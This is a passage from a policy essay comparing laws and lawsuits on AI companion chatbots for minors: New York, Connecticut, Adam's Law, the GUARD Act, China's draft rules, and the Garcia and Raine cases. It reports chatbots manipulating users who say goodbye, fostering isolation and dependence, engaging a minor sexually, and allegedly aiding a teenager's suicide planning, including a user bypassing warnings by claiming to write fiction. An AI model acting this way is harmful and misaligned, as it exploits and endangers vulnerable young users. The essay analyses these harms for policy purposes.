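Only the attorney general can sue under the final text, although the bill as introduced would also have let affected users sue. A court can impose civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, award damages, and order an operator to give up profits or destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The text doesn't specify whether each reply is a separate violation. If a court decided that it was, a thousand unlawful replies could bring penalties of up to $25 million.

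### Three ordinary replies under the New York law

Suppose a student pastes in the opening of an essay on *Macbeth* and asks whether it works. The chatbot replies, "Great start! I think your second sentence is the strongest, so move it to the top." Read literally, "I think" presents a personal opinion, and "Great start!" is flattery if the opening is mediocre. The operator could easily fix both by having the chatbot say, "Your second sentence states the argument most clearly. Try putting it first," which gives the same help.

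The next afternoon, the student asks for practice with quadratic equations, and the chatbot replies, "Last time you kept losing the minus signs, so start with these three." This reply is unlawful if trouble with minus signs counts as a matter "personal to the user", a phrase the law does not define. A reminder that she had said maths made her anxious would almost certainly break the rule. A cautious operator might erase everything about her between sessions, which would make the chatbot a worse tutor.

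The last case is the girl from the previous section whose friends went to the cinema without her. This time she asks only what she should text them. The chatbot replies, "That sounds really hurtful. You could ask if they're free on Saturday. Is there someone at home you could talk to?" Suggesting that she talk to an adult is fine. But she asked for wording and did not mention her feelings, so "That sounds really hurtful" may go beyond a direct response. It would be much safer if she had written that she was hurt. In the earlier example, the plain chatbot also reminded her that Leila had been kind to her last week. That reminder would probably be unlawful in New York, even though it pointed her towards a friend.

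Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can issue regulations to clarify this. Until then, operators facing large penalties will probably read the list broadly and make their chatbots emotionally flat. Many supporters would not mind, since such a chatbot can still help with schoolwork. Critics also object on free-speech grounds, which a later section covers.

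The list is broad, but it may miss one of the clearest examples of manipulation, the "one more thing" reply that De Freitas and colleagues tested on users saying goodbye. That reply contains no flattery, claim of a relationship or obvious emotional appeal, and it need not override any safeguard. The attorney general might have to add it by regulation.

### Connecticut's narrower rule

Connecticut's law takes effect on the same day but lets minors have a companion under certain conditions. The companion sections start on 1 January 2027, according to the text of Public Act 26-15, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Some accounts give October 2026, probably because other parts of the act began then, as BCLP's *Connecticut's Online Safety Act* explains.

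The act covers chatbots that give human-like replies and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It excludes several kinds of product, including game characters that can discuss only the game. An operator that knows or has reason to believe a user is under 18 may not provide a companion unless it has taken measures to prevent conduct such as romantic or sexual interaction, encouraging self-harm, and discouraging the user from seeking help. The act also lists manipulative techniques meant to prolong use, such as excessive praise, feigned loneliness when the user wants to leave, and telling the user that the relationship depends on a purchase.

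Connecticut's legislators targeted abuses of the relationship between teenagers and chatbots but did not ban the relationship itself. A Connecticut teenager could therefore keep a chatbot that calls itself her friend, remembers her birthday and has opinions about her music, all of which New York forbids.

Connecticut's law and the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025 also differ in what an operator has to achieve. Connecticut requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards", so one bad reply would not by itself prove a violation. The California bill would have barred operators from offering children any companion foreseeably capable of listed harms. Almost any language model can produce a harmful reply under some conditions, so that test could have amounted to a ban. Connecticut's test risks being too lenient, because companion apps have few settled standards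 and current practice is poor. In the farewell audit, five of the six apps replied manipulatively at least some of the time.

Another difficulty is the word "intended" in the act's ban on manipulative techniques "intended to extend interaction". A system like Chai's can learn to favour such techniques without any employee intending it. Connecticut's attorney general might answer that a company that trains its system for longer conversations intends to extend them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the act also leaves other terms undefined, including "inappropriate emotional dependence".

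### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act would go furthest, by barring minors from companions altogether. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in October 2025 with Blumenthal, a Democrat, and other senators from both parties. In the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee reported in May 2026, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in either of two ways. The first is to persistently suggest affection or attachment, or engage with a user's emotional disclosures. The second is to keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

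This definition depends on how the chatbot behaves, not how the company markets it. A general-purpose assistant that only corrects essays would not be covered, but one that comforts a student night after night might be. Its operator would then have to keep minors from using it or change how it responds to them.

Operators that broke the ban would face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to harm themselves or others. Offenders could be fined up to $250,000.

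The committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026. According to Roll Call, an amendment limited the bill's age checks to companion chatbots and narrowed the offence concerning sexual conversations, which originally covered chatbots that merely posed a risk of engaging in them. Parents who had lost children watched the vote (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

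After one committee approved it unanimously, the bill went onto the Senate's calendar, where it could wait for a vote of the full chamber. Meanwhile another Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some of them on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that these clash with a package the House has already passed, which several senators called "toothless". There is still no federal ban, and in late October *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

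### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

One large operator, Character.AI, has already tried something close to a ban. On 29 October 2025, while facing lawsuits from several families, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. It began using software to estimate users' ages and kept some creative features open to minors. In late November it added Stories, in which users choose between paths in a tale instead of talking freely with a character.

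Stories shows roughly what the company was still willing to offer teenagers. They could enjoy a fictional character but could no longer tell it about their day and receive a reply written for them, which removed most of what makes a character a confidant.

Outsiders know little about the ban's effects. The company had said that minors made up less than 10% of its users, based largely on the ages users gave. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, expected to lose some of these minors. Some teenagers posting online were angry or grieved for characters they had talked to for months, while others admitted that they had been using the app too much. At least one was furious at the ban but hoped it would end an addiction.

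Such posts cannot show how many teenagers slept better, saw more of their friends, lied about their age or moved to another chatbot. Moving would have been easy, because one company's ban doesn't apply to its competitors, and many more US teenagers already use ChatGPT than Character.AI. This is a practical argument for a law as broad as New York's, since a narrower one might only change which product a lonely teenager confides in.

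### The harm of losing a companion

Taking a companion away can also hurt its user. The best-known case involved adults. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play from the app worldwide. Characters that had been affectionate for months or years began deflecting their users' advances. Many users said their partner had become a stranger, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

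De Freitas and colleagues studied this episode in a 2024 working paper on identity discontinuity in relationships with AI. They found that users felt the update had replaced their companion with someone else, and that those who felt this more strongly tended to mourn more. The communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, an app that shut down in September 2023. Some were indifferent, while others described the loss as a death.

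These studies cover adults, and people who answer surveys or post about losing a companion are likely to be among the most attached. A teenager's grief could be milder or worse. Still, anyone who supports a law because teenagers get attached to companions also has to take seriously the pain of losing one.

Supporters of a ban reply that this pain strengthens their case. If a software update can leave an adult grieving, they argue, the company has a power over its users that it should not have over children. Companies also close, change models and raise prices, so even without a ban, a teenager who forms a bond with a companion will probably lose it eventually, at a time they did not choose. A ban would prevent that loss for children who have not yet started using companions.

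That reply works well for future users but does little for a 15-year-old who already depends on a companion. How the operator withdraws it matters a great deal to her. Character.AI gave about four weeks' notice and gradually lowered its time limits. An operator could also let users save their conversations, explain the change plainly and help them find a person to talk to. The GUARD Act contains no such transition. It would take effect 180 days after enactment, and on that day operators would have to freeze every existing companion account until they had verified that the user was an adult.

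The effects of New York's law could resemble the Replika episode more closely. An operator can comply by keeping a character's name and face but removing its affection, its opinions and its memory of earlier days. Similar changes made Replika users feel they had lost someone. Operators had 65 days between the signing and the start date, and the law does not stop them from using that time to prepare their users. From 1 January, though, an operator would be breaking the law if its character told a child that it would miss her.

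## The view that minors may use companions if operators owe them a duty of care

Supporters of a duty of care would let minors keep using companions but require operators to look for foreseeable dangers and reduce them before release. They include the three California legislators behind Adam's Law (SB 1119), which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. OpenAI, which will have to obey the law, also supported it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt the same principle.

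### The case for access with safeguards

This view starts from the benefits teenagers get from chatbots. In a letter asking Newsom to sign the bill, OpenAI (2026) writes that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. That is a good reason to let a 15-year-old use ChatGPT, but it has little bearing on companionship. A chatbot can explain chemistry without acting like a friend, and New York's law relies on that distinction.

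The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), comes closer to defending companionship itself. It quotes researchers who found that people value companions for comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgement, and that companions often supplement human relationships instead of replacing them. The same researchers warn that relying on a companion can crowd out other people, especially for younger users. Their list of benefits includes romantic and sexual exploration, so it describes adults as well as teenagers.

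Supporters also argue that voluntary safeguards don't last. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out that large AI companies have kept only about half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. More recently, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney has made an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to its technology. Whoever acquires the technology would not have to keep Character.AI's voluntary ban on open-ended chat for minors, but would be bound by a legal duty of care if one existed.

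### What a duty of care requires

Drivers owe pedestrians a duty of care, which means they must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Suppose a 14-year-old tells an AI companion about a quarrel with her mother, and it replies, "You don't need her. You have me." She stops confiding in her mother, and her depression gets worse. A court deciding whether the operator was negligent would consider four things.

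**Foreseeability.** The operator need only have predicted that replies of this kind could seriously harm some young users, not that this girl would become ill. Published tests make that risk harder for operators to deny. Singh and colleagues found that some models often encouraged a simulated adult's attachment.

**Reasonable precaution.** The law does not demand perfect safety. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A person is careless if they leave out a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

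B < P × L

If a flaw gives each of 100,000 young users a 1 in 25,000 chance per year of an illness that a court would value at $300,000, the operator should expect four cases a year, or $1.2 million of harm. Refusing to spend $200,000 on a fix would then be careless. Courts seldom do this arithmetic literally, and nobody could do it with much confidence for companions, because the probability of harm is mostly unknown.

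The operator breaches its duty if it falls short of what a reasonable company would have done. One bad reply does not prove a breach, but an operator's failure to ever test how the character responds to family quarrels would be much stronger evidence of one.

To establish causation, the girl must also show that the breach contributed to her illness. This is often the hardest part, because children who are already lonely and unhappy are more likely to confide in chatbots.

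Ordinary negligence law applies these tests after someone has been hurt, but Adam's Law turns part of the duty into tasks that an operator must complete even if no one is hurt.

### What Adam's Law requires

The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI after his death. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. It covers users under 18. An operator must establish a user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

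The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator to assess the risks of a new or substantially modified companion before releasing it. The operator must evaluate harms such as reasonably foreseeable physical harm and severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child". It must name the public tests and research it consulted, justify any decision to rely on public tests alone, and take documented steps to reduce the risks it finds. The duty begins on 1 July 2027. A chatbot already available on that date needs no assessment until the operator changes it substantially, though most operators change their models often.

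The phrase "a reasonable child" could let an operator argue that the assessment does not cover a reply harmful only to a severely depressed 13-year-old. But children like her are among the most likely to confide in a chatbot.

From July 2027, the default settings limit a minor to one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day in total with one operator's companions, as press accounts correctly reported. Notifications are off by default. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Time spent on one company's app does not count toward the daily limit on another's.

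The rule on memory is more complicated than those accounts suggested. Persistent memory is off by default, but the law does not count information needed for the child's safety or for user preferences, including educational settings, as persistent memory. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the law appears to let an operator leave memory on if controls stop the chatbot from using it to revive risky topics. Those teenagers may also reopen an old conversation, as long as the operator does not build a lasting profile from it.

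OpenAI had argued for this kind of flexibility. O'Leary (2026) writes in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that memory lets teenagers continue long learning projects and helps ChatGPT detect worrying patterns. Both uses are plausible, but memory also makes a companion harder to leave, and California leaves the choice about memory to parents for younger teenagers. A 15-year-old whose companion stops remembering her on 1 July could feel a milder version of what Replika users felt in 2023.

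The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards minors. Several match the design features described earlier. The chatbot should not claim to have emotions, express romantic interest, praise the child out of proportion, encourage reliance on it for emotional support, or ask for purchases to keep the relationship going. It also should not discourage breaks, a rule that would probably cover the "one more thing" reply to a goodbye, which New York's list may miss.

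The law restricts advertising to children but doesn't ban it. An operator may not track a child across other companies' services to choose adverts, or target adverts using personal information from a chat. If a boy writes that he wants new running shoes, the operator may still show him a clearly labelled shoe advert during that session, but it can't add his interest to a profile. Operators also may not sell children's personal information gathered through the chatbot, and may use it only for purposes such as running the service, keeping users safe and complying with the law.

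### Audits and enforcement

Operators must have their first independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before first offering a companion if that is later, and another every two years. An update that the operator's own assessment rates as riskier for children needs an audit before release. The auditor must have no financial stake in the operator, and the operator may not tie payment to the result. The lead auditor signs the report under penalty of perjury. If AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by January 2027, a second version of these rules will apply instead, without the signature and independence requirements.

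The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. California's attorney general gets a somewhat fuller summary and can demand the whole report for cause, but must keep it confidential. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This probably exempts most dedicated companion apps, including the ones that De Freitas and colleagues found using manipulative farewells. So for several years the audits will mainly cover large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. American Innovators Network, which opposed the bill, had complained that it would burden startups disproportionately.

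Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could therefore cost $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting for them, can also sue, but only over the rules on how the chatbot treats minors, such as the default settings and the 14 behaviours. A family can't sue under this law merely because a company skipped its risk assessment. A claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

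### How it changes SB 243

Adam's Law builds on SB 243, a 2025 California law that Padilla also wrote. SB 243 mainly required notices and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The Assembly committee's analysis sets out the terms of SB 243, and the table compares them with the enacted text of Adam's Law.

| Subject | SB 243 (2025) | Adam's Law (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before release | None | Risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks |
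| Time | Reminder to take a break at least every three hours | Default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day |
| Memory and notifications | No rule | Off by default, with exceptions for memory |
| Harmful replies to minors | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and requests | Reasonable measures against 14 behaviours |
| Adverts and data | No rule | Limits on targeting, sale and use |
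| Reporting | Yearly report to the state's suicide prevention office from July 2027 | Audit every two years, with first reports due by 2029 |
| Private lawsuits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages for a harmed child |

The new law also deletes SB 243's rules for users known to be minors, including the three-hour reminder. TechNet, an industry group, had objected that the two laws overlapped. The deletion has no delayed start date, so under California's usual timetable it takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacement rules. Unless another law covers those six months, Californian teenagers will have fewer specific protections during that time than they have now.

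OpenAI changed course before it supported the new law. In *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (October 2025), the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan accused the company of working against stronger rules. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, then halted it after other child-safety groups criticised the measure and the process. SB 1119 built on the measure's framework.

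The bill became weaker in some respects before it reached Newsom. The July version required yearly audits, allowed punitive damages and gave qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. The final text does not expressly provide for any of these. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records the last amendments on 28 August, the date of OpenAI's letter. Gizmodo covered reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to reach Newsom before the vote, but it was unclear whether he had influenced any changes. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly that week.

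### Colorado and the meaning of "reasonable measures"

Adam's Law does not define how much effort counts as "reasonable measures". Colorado's attorney general has tried to do so for a similar law, the Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing replies to minors that simulate "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports".

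On 11 August 2026 the attorney general proposed rules listing factors his office would consider. According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), these include which safeguards were available, how well they worked, and whether the operator tested and monitored its chatbot, fixed problems and kept records.

Before releasing its chatbot, a hypothetical operator runs 1,000 conversations in which a simulated 14-year-old says her friends are ignoring her. In 80 of them, the character replies with something like "I'd be lost without you." The operator rewrites the persona and repeats the test, and the number falls to 5. It records both results and checks a sample of real conversations each month. If a bad reply later reaches a real child, the operator can use these records to show that it took the problem seriously. A rival that never ran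 the test would have no such evidence, even if its chatbot happened to behave better.

The statute's wording leaves a gap that such rules may not close. A chatbot that writes "I'd be lost without you" is simulating its own dependence on the user. "Tell me before you tell anyone else" may do more to make the user dependent, but the chatbot isn't simulating dependence, so Colorado would have to argue that the message isolates the child from other people.

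The rules were still not final when the attorney general's office held its hearing on 26 October, though it had published a revised draft dated 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, by Crenshaw (2026) for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed some of the changes but asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations. The office had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, a promise that would not bind it later. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer and children's organisations pressed for stronger rules at the same stage.

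### Which products the laws cover

A duty of care achieves little if the products that teenagers use most are exempt. California defines a companion as a system that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The Assembly committee concluded that ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify. In a letter to colleagues about SB 243, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025) insisted on covering general-purpose models because people regularly use them as companions.

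Companies have sought narrower definitions elsewhere. In September, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes similar bills in six states. Five of them contain an exception for web applications, which could let companies such as Google or Meta avoid the rules. The most restrictive of these bills left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general, so injured families could not sue.

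There is a fair argument for exempting some chatbots, since a broad definition of a companion could impose costly duties on a small shop whose chatbot only tracks parcels. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would exempt chatbots based on their task. A chatbot that answers billing questions or books appointments would be exempt, provided it can't produce sexually explicit material or hold a conversation about suicide. To decide whether a product is a business tool, the department would consider several factors, including whether any consumer can use it. That test would make it hard to exempt a popular assistant just because companies also buy it.

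### Other states and Congress

Tobey and colleagues counted 12 states with companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026. The laws in California, Hawaii and New York were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The count predates Adam's Law and New York's second law, S9051B.

| Requirement | States, as of September 2026 |
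|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to AI | All 12 |
| Have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | All 12 |
| Give minors extra protection | All except New York and Rhode Island |
| Use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age | Colorado, and Georgia in some cases |
| Take further steps when signs of crisis are severe or repeated | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon |

S9051B gives New York the strictest rules for minors of any state on the list. It prohibits specific features, whereas most of the other states require some version of "reasonable measures", so the duty-of-care approach is more common.

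Congress has not followed, and Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them. The conflicting House and Senate child-safety packages grew out of a longer argument about this duty. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, reintroduced in May 2025, would require online platforms to use reasonable care in designing features that could harm minors. Its sponsors wrote it mainly for social media. A House version from December 2025 replaced that duty with a requirement to maintain reasonable policies and procedures, and would have overridden state laws on the same subjects. If Congress chose similar wording for chatbots, a federal law could leave Californian children with less protection than Adam's Law gives them.

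### China's approach

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has proposed that operators watch users more actively. On 27 December 2025 it published draft measures for "anthropomorphic interactive services", AI services that imitate human personality and engage people emotionally. The final measures may differ in detail.

Under the draft, an operator could not design its service to replace social contact or make users dependent. It would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene if it found extreme distress or addiction. It would also have to let users leave without obstruction, which would rule out the manipulative replies to goodbyes that are common in American apps.

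Minors would need a guardian's explicit consent to use a service for emotional companionship. Guardians could see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters, and limit time and spending. If any user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, a human employee would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a security assessment.

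California's time limits work the same way for every child, so an operator can apply them without judging anyone's state of mind. The Chinese draft could cover an adult who is becoming dependent, or a teenager who is in trouble after twenty minutes. But the operator would have to analyse private conversations for signs of emotional weakness, and it could use the same analysis to learn which users would find it hardest to leave.

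### Vague standards and paper audits

Wilson (2026), in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, reports that parents who campaigned for stronger rules in the state objected to both "reasonable measures" and "technically feasible measures" as too weak because they leave too much to the companies. Businesses, by contrast, worry that they won't know what the law required until a prosecutor or jury tells them.

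Supporters of a duty of care can reply that courts have applied the "reasonable" standard to new products for more than a century, and that fixed lists like New York's also have faults. Adam's Law combines fixed rules with a broader risk assessment. A company can check in an afternoon whether its app stops after an hour, while the risk assessment is meant to catch dangers legislators didn't foresee.

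The worry about paperwork is harder to answer. An auditor under Adam's Law reports whether the operator has set up policies and followed them, and describes how the operator tested its safeguards. But the law sets no maximum rate of harmful replies and does not require the auditor to talk to the chatbot, so an operator with excellent records could pass even if its product is mediocre.

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, is a warning against relying on operators to assess their own chatbots. OpenAI's letter to Newsom presented it as proof that the company was already putting the bill's principles into practice. In October, Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk", finding among other things that it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to help. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a legal duty to assess risks would probably have led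 OpenAI to find the problem before launch. That is possible, but OpenAI already had detailed rules for teenage users and strong reasons to look for failures in such conversations, and it was an outside group that found the problem by testing the product. Under Adam's Law, the operator assesses its own chatbot before release, and the first outside audits may not come until 2029.

Even an imperfect assessment would leave a written record of which dangers a company knew about and what it decided to do about them. If a child were later harmed, that record could make it much harder for the company to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

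## The view that courts should hold companies liable

Supporters of liability believe that companies should pay when their chatbots injure people, and that courts can make them do so under existing law. They include bereaved parents such as Megan Garcia, state attorneys general, and two organisations that represent many of the families, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law. Some also campaign for new statutes. But the main duties in Adam's Law begin only in July 2027. Garcia's son died in 2024 and Adam Raine in 2025, so their families can seek compensation only under older law.

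### The case for using existing law

Legislators who ban specific features have to guess which ones will do harm, and operators can invent substitutes for anything banned. A jury instead decides whether the design the company sold was unreasonably dangerous. Courts have dealt with cars, drugs and lawnmowers this way without waiting for a legislature to describe each new defect.

Lawsuits can also bring out evidence that outsiders never see. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. In litigation over social media, court filings made public in November 2025 described an internal Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it had ended the study because the method was flawed. A lawyer with access to a companion app's training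 records might find out where its manipulative replies to users' goodbyes come from, which De Freitas and colleagues could not determine.

The prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to act before a regulator makes them. OpenAI announced parental controls soon after the Raines sued, and Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat from minors while several families were suing it. Journalists and legislators were also pressing both companies at the time, so these changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

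### What an injured user has to prove

Most of these suits combine several claims. A design defect claim concerns the product, so the family doesn't have to show that anyone at the company was careless. In California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are, a family can prove a defect in two ways. It can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design caused the injury, in which case the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

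Jurors weighing those risks can consider whether a safer design was feasible. A competitor's safer product is good evidence that it was, and a family could point to Flourish, the companion app that didn't manipulate users when they said goodbye.

A failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers that the company knew or should have known about and that users would not notice. A mother who thinks an app is for making up stories may not know that it will carry on a romance with her 14-year-old. If she sues, she also has to show that a warning would have changed what happened, which is difficult if she never reads warnings.

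A negligence claim concerns the company's conduct and depends on the tests of foreseeability, precaution, breach and causation described in the previous section. A deception claim concerns what the company told the public. One set of facts can support all four claims, so a family that loses on one may still win on another.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in October 2024. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a request, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and Conway summarised them on that basis in the court's *Order* (2025). No court ever decided whether they were true.

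Garcia alleged that her son, Sewell Setzer, downloaded the app in April 2023, aged 14, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the chats were sexual, and one character asked him to stay faithful to it. Within a few months he had become withdrawn and left his school's junior basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 they confiscated his phone. Five days later he found the phone and told the character that he would come home to it. The character urged him to do so, and he died by suicide shortly afterwards.

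Character.AI argued that its app was a service, so product liability law did not apply. American courts seldom treat words or ideas as products. For example, they have rejected claims that a video game was a defective product because its story inspired violence. Conway separated Garcia's complaints about what the characters wrote from her complaints about the app's design, which included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms, and the lack of any way for users to exclude indecent content. Conway held that the app was a product for the purposes of the design claims, since the harmful chats were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

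The line between design and expression will be hard to draw in other cases. If an operator trains a model to write "I missed you", the sentence is both a design choice and expression. The clearest design claims involve things outside the conversation, such as age checks, but many families' most serious complaints are about what the chatbot wrote.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the whole case. Conway accepted that Character.AI could defend its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared their characters to those in video games, which the amendment also protects, but did not explain why words that a language model strings together express anything. Conway also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had questioned whether a person makes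 an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to an AI.

The free-speech group FIRE calls this analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* The criticism has some merit, since people read a chatbot's replies for their meaning, regardless of who or what wrote them. Conway's wording left the defendants free to raise the point again later in the case.

Her ruling on negligence could prove just as important. In Florida, a company ordinarily has no duty to prevent the suicide of someone outside its custody, and Garcia conceded that Character.AI had no physical custody of her son. Conway relied instead on the broader principle that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk must take precautions if they can control that risk. She found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that the defendants knew the risks, including that Google's own researchers had warned about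 an earlier model.

| Claim | Main point in dispute | Result in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Whether the app was a product | Went ahead for design, but not for ideas or expression |
| Failure to warn | Whether Garcia had to allege a history of heeding warnings | Went ahead |
| Negligence | Whether the company owed Sewell a duty | Went ahead |
| Breach of a law protecting children from simulated sexual acts online | Whether the chats counted as such acts | Went ahead |
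| Deceptive practices | Whether Sewell was misled | Went ahead, because Garcia alleged that he believed the characters were real |
| Unjust enrichment | Whether he received fair value for his fees and data | Went ahead |
| Aiding and abetting, against Google | Whether Google knew of the defect and gave substantial help | Went ahead |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Whether the conduct was outrageous and aimed at Garcia | Dismissed |

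Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) called the decision "truly historic". The ruling allowed the case to continue, but Garcia would still have had to prove her allegations.

She never had to, because the parties settled. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, cites a court filing of 7 January 2026 showing that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. They seem to have taken longer, because Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, puts the settlement and dismissal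 in October.

The court documents did not disclose the settlement's terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026), so the public doesn't know how much the companies paid or whether they agreed to change anything. The case also set no binding precedent. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but no appeal court will now review it. Garcia still had good reason to settle, and a grieving parent has no obligation to run a test case for everyone else. A trial would have exposed her son's private messages to cross-examination, and she might have lost.

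### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by November. They say that ChatGPT at first encouraged him to think positively, but that from January it gave him information that helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

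The allegations about monitoring matter most legally. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software estimated the probability that each of Adam's messages concerned self-harm. It flagged 377 of them, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The Raines allege that the company did nothing in response. They also say that before releasing the model Adam used, OpenAI removed a safeguard that would have ended such conversations.

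If the Raines can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger. Garcia relied mainly on general warnings about chatbots, whereas the Raines say OpenAI's own system identified the danger to their son. The company has a better foreseeability argument in a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It contends that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

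OpenAI called Adam's death devastating but denied responsibility in its formal response in November 2025. It said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had suffered from suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, had found information elsewhere, and had bypassed warnings by claiming to be developing a character. It argued that he had broken terms of service that forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm.

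The 100 referrals could help either side. They show that ChatGPT often did what crisis experts would want, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. The argument about terms of service is weaker, because a company can easily foresee that a suicidal teenager will ignore its terms.

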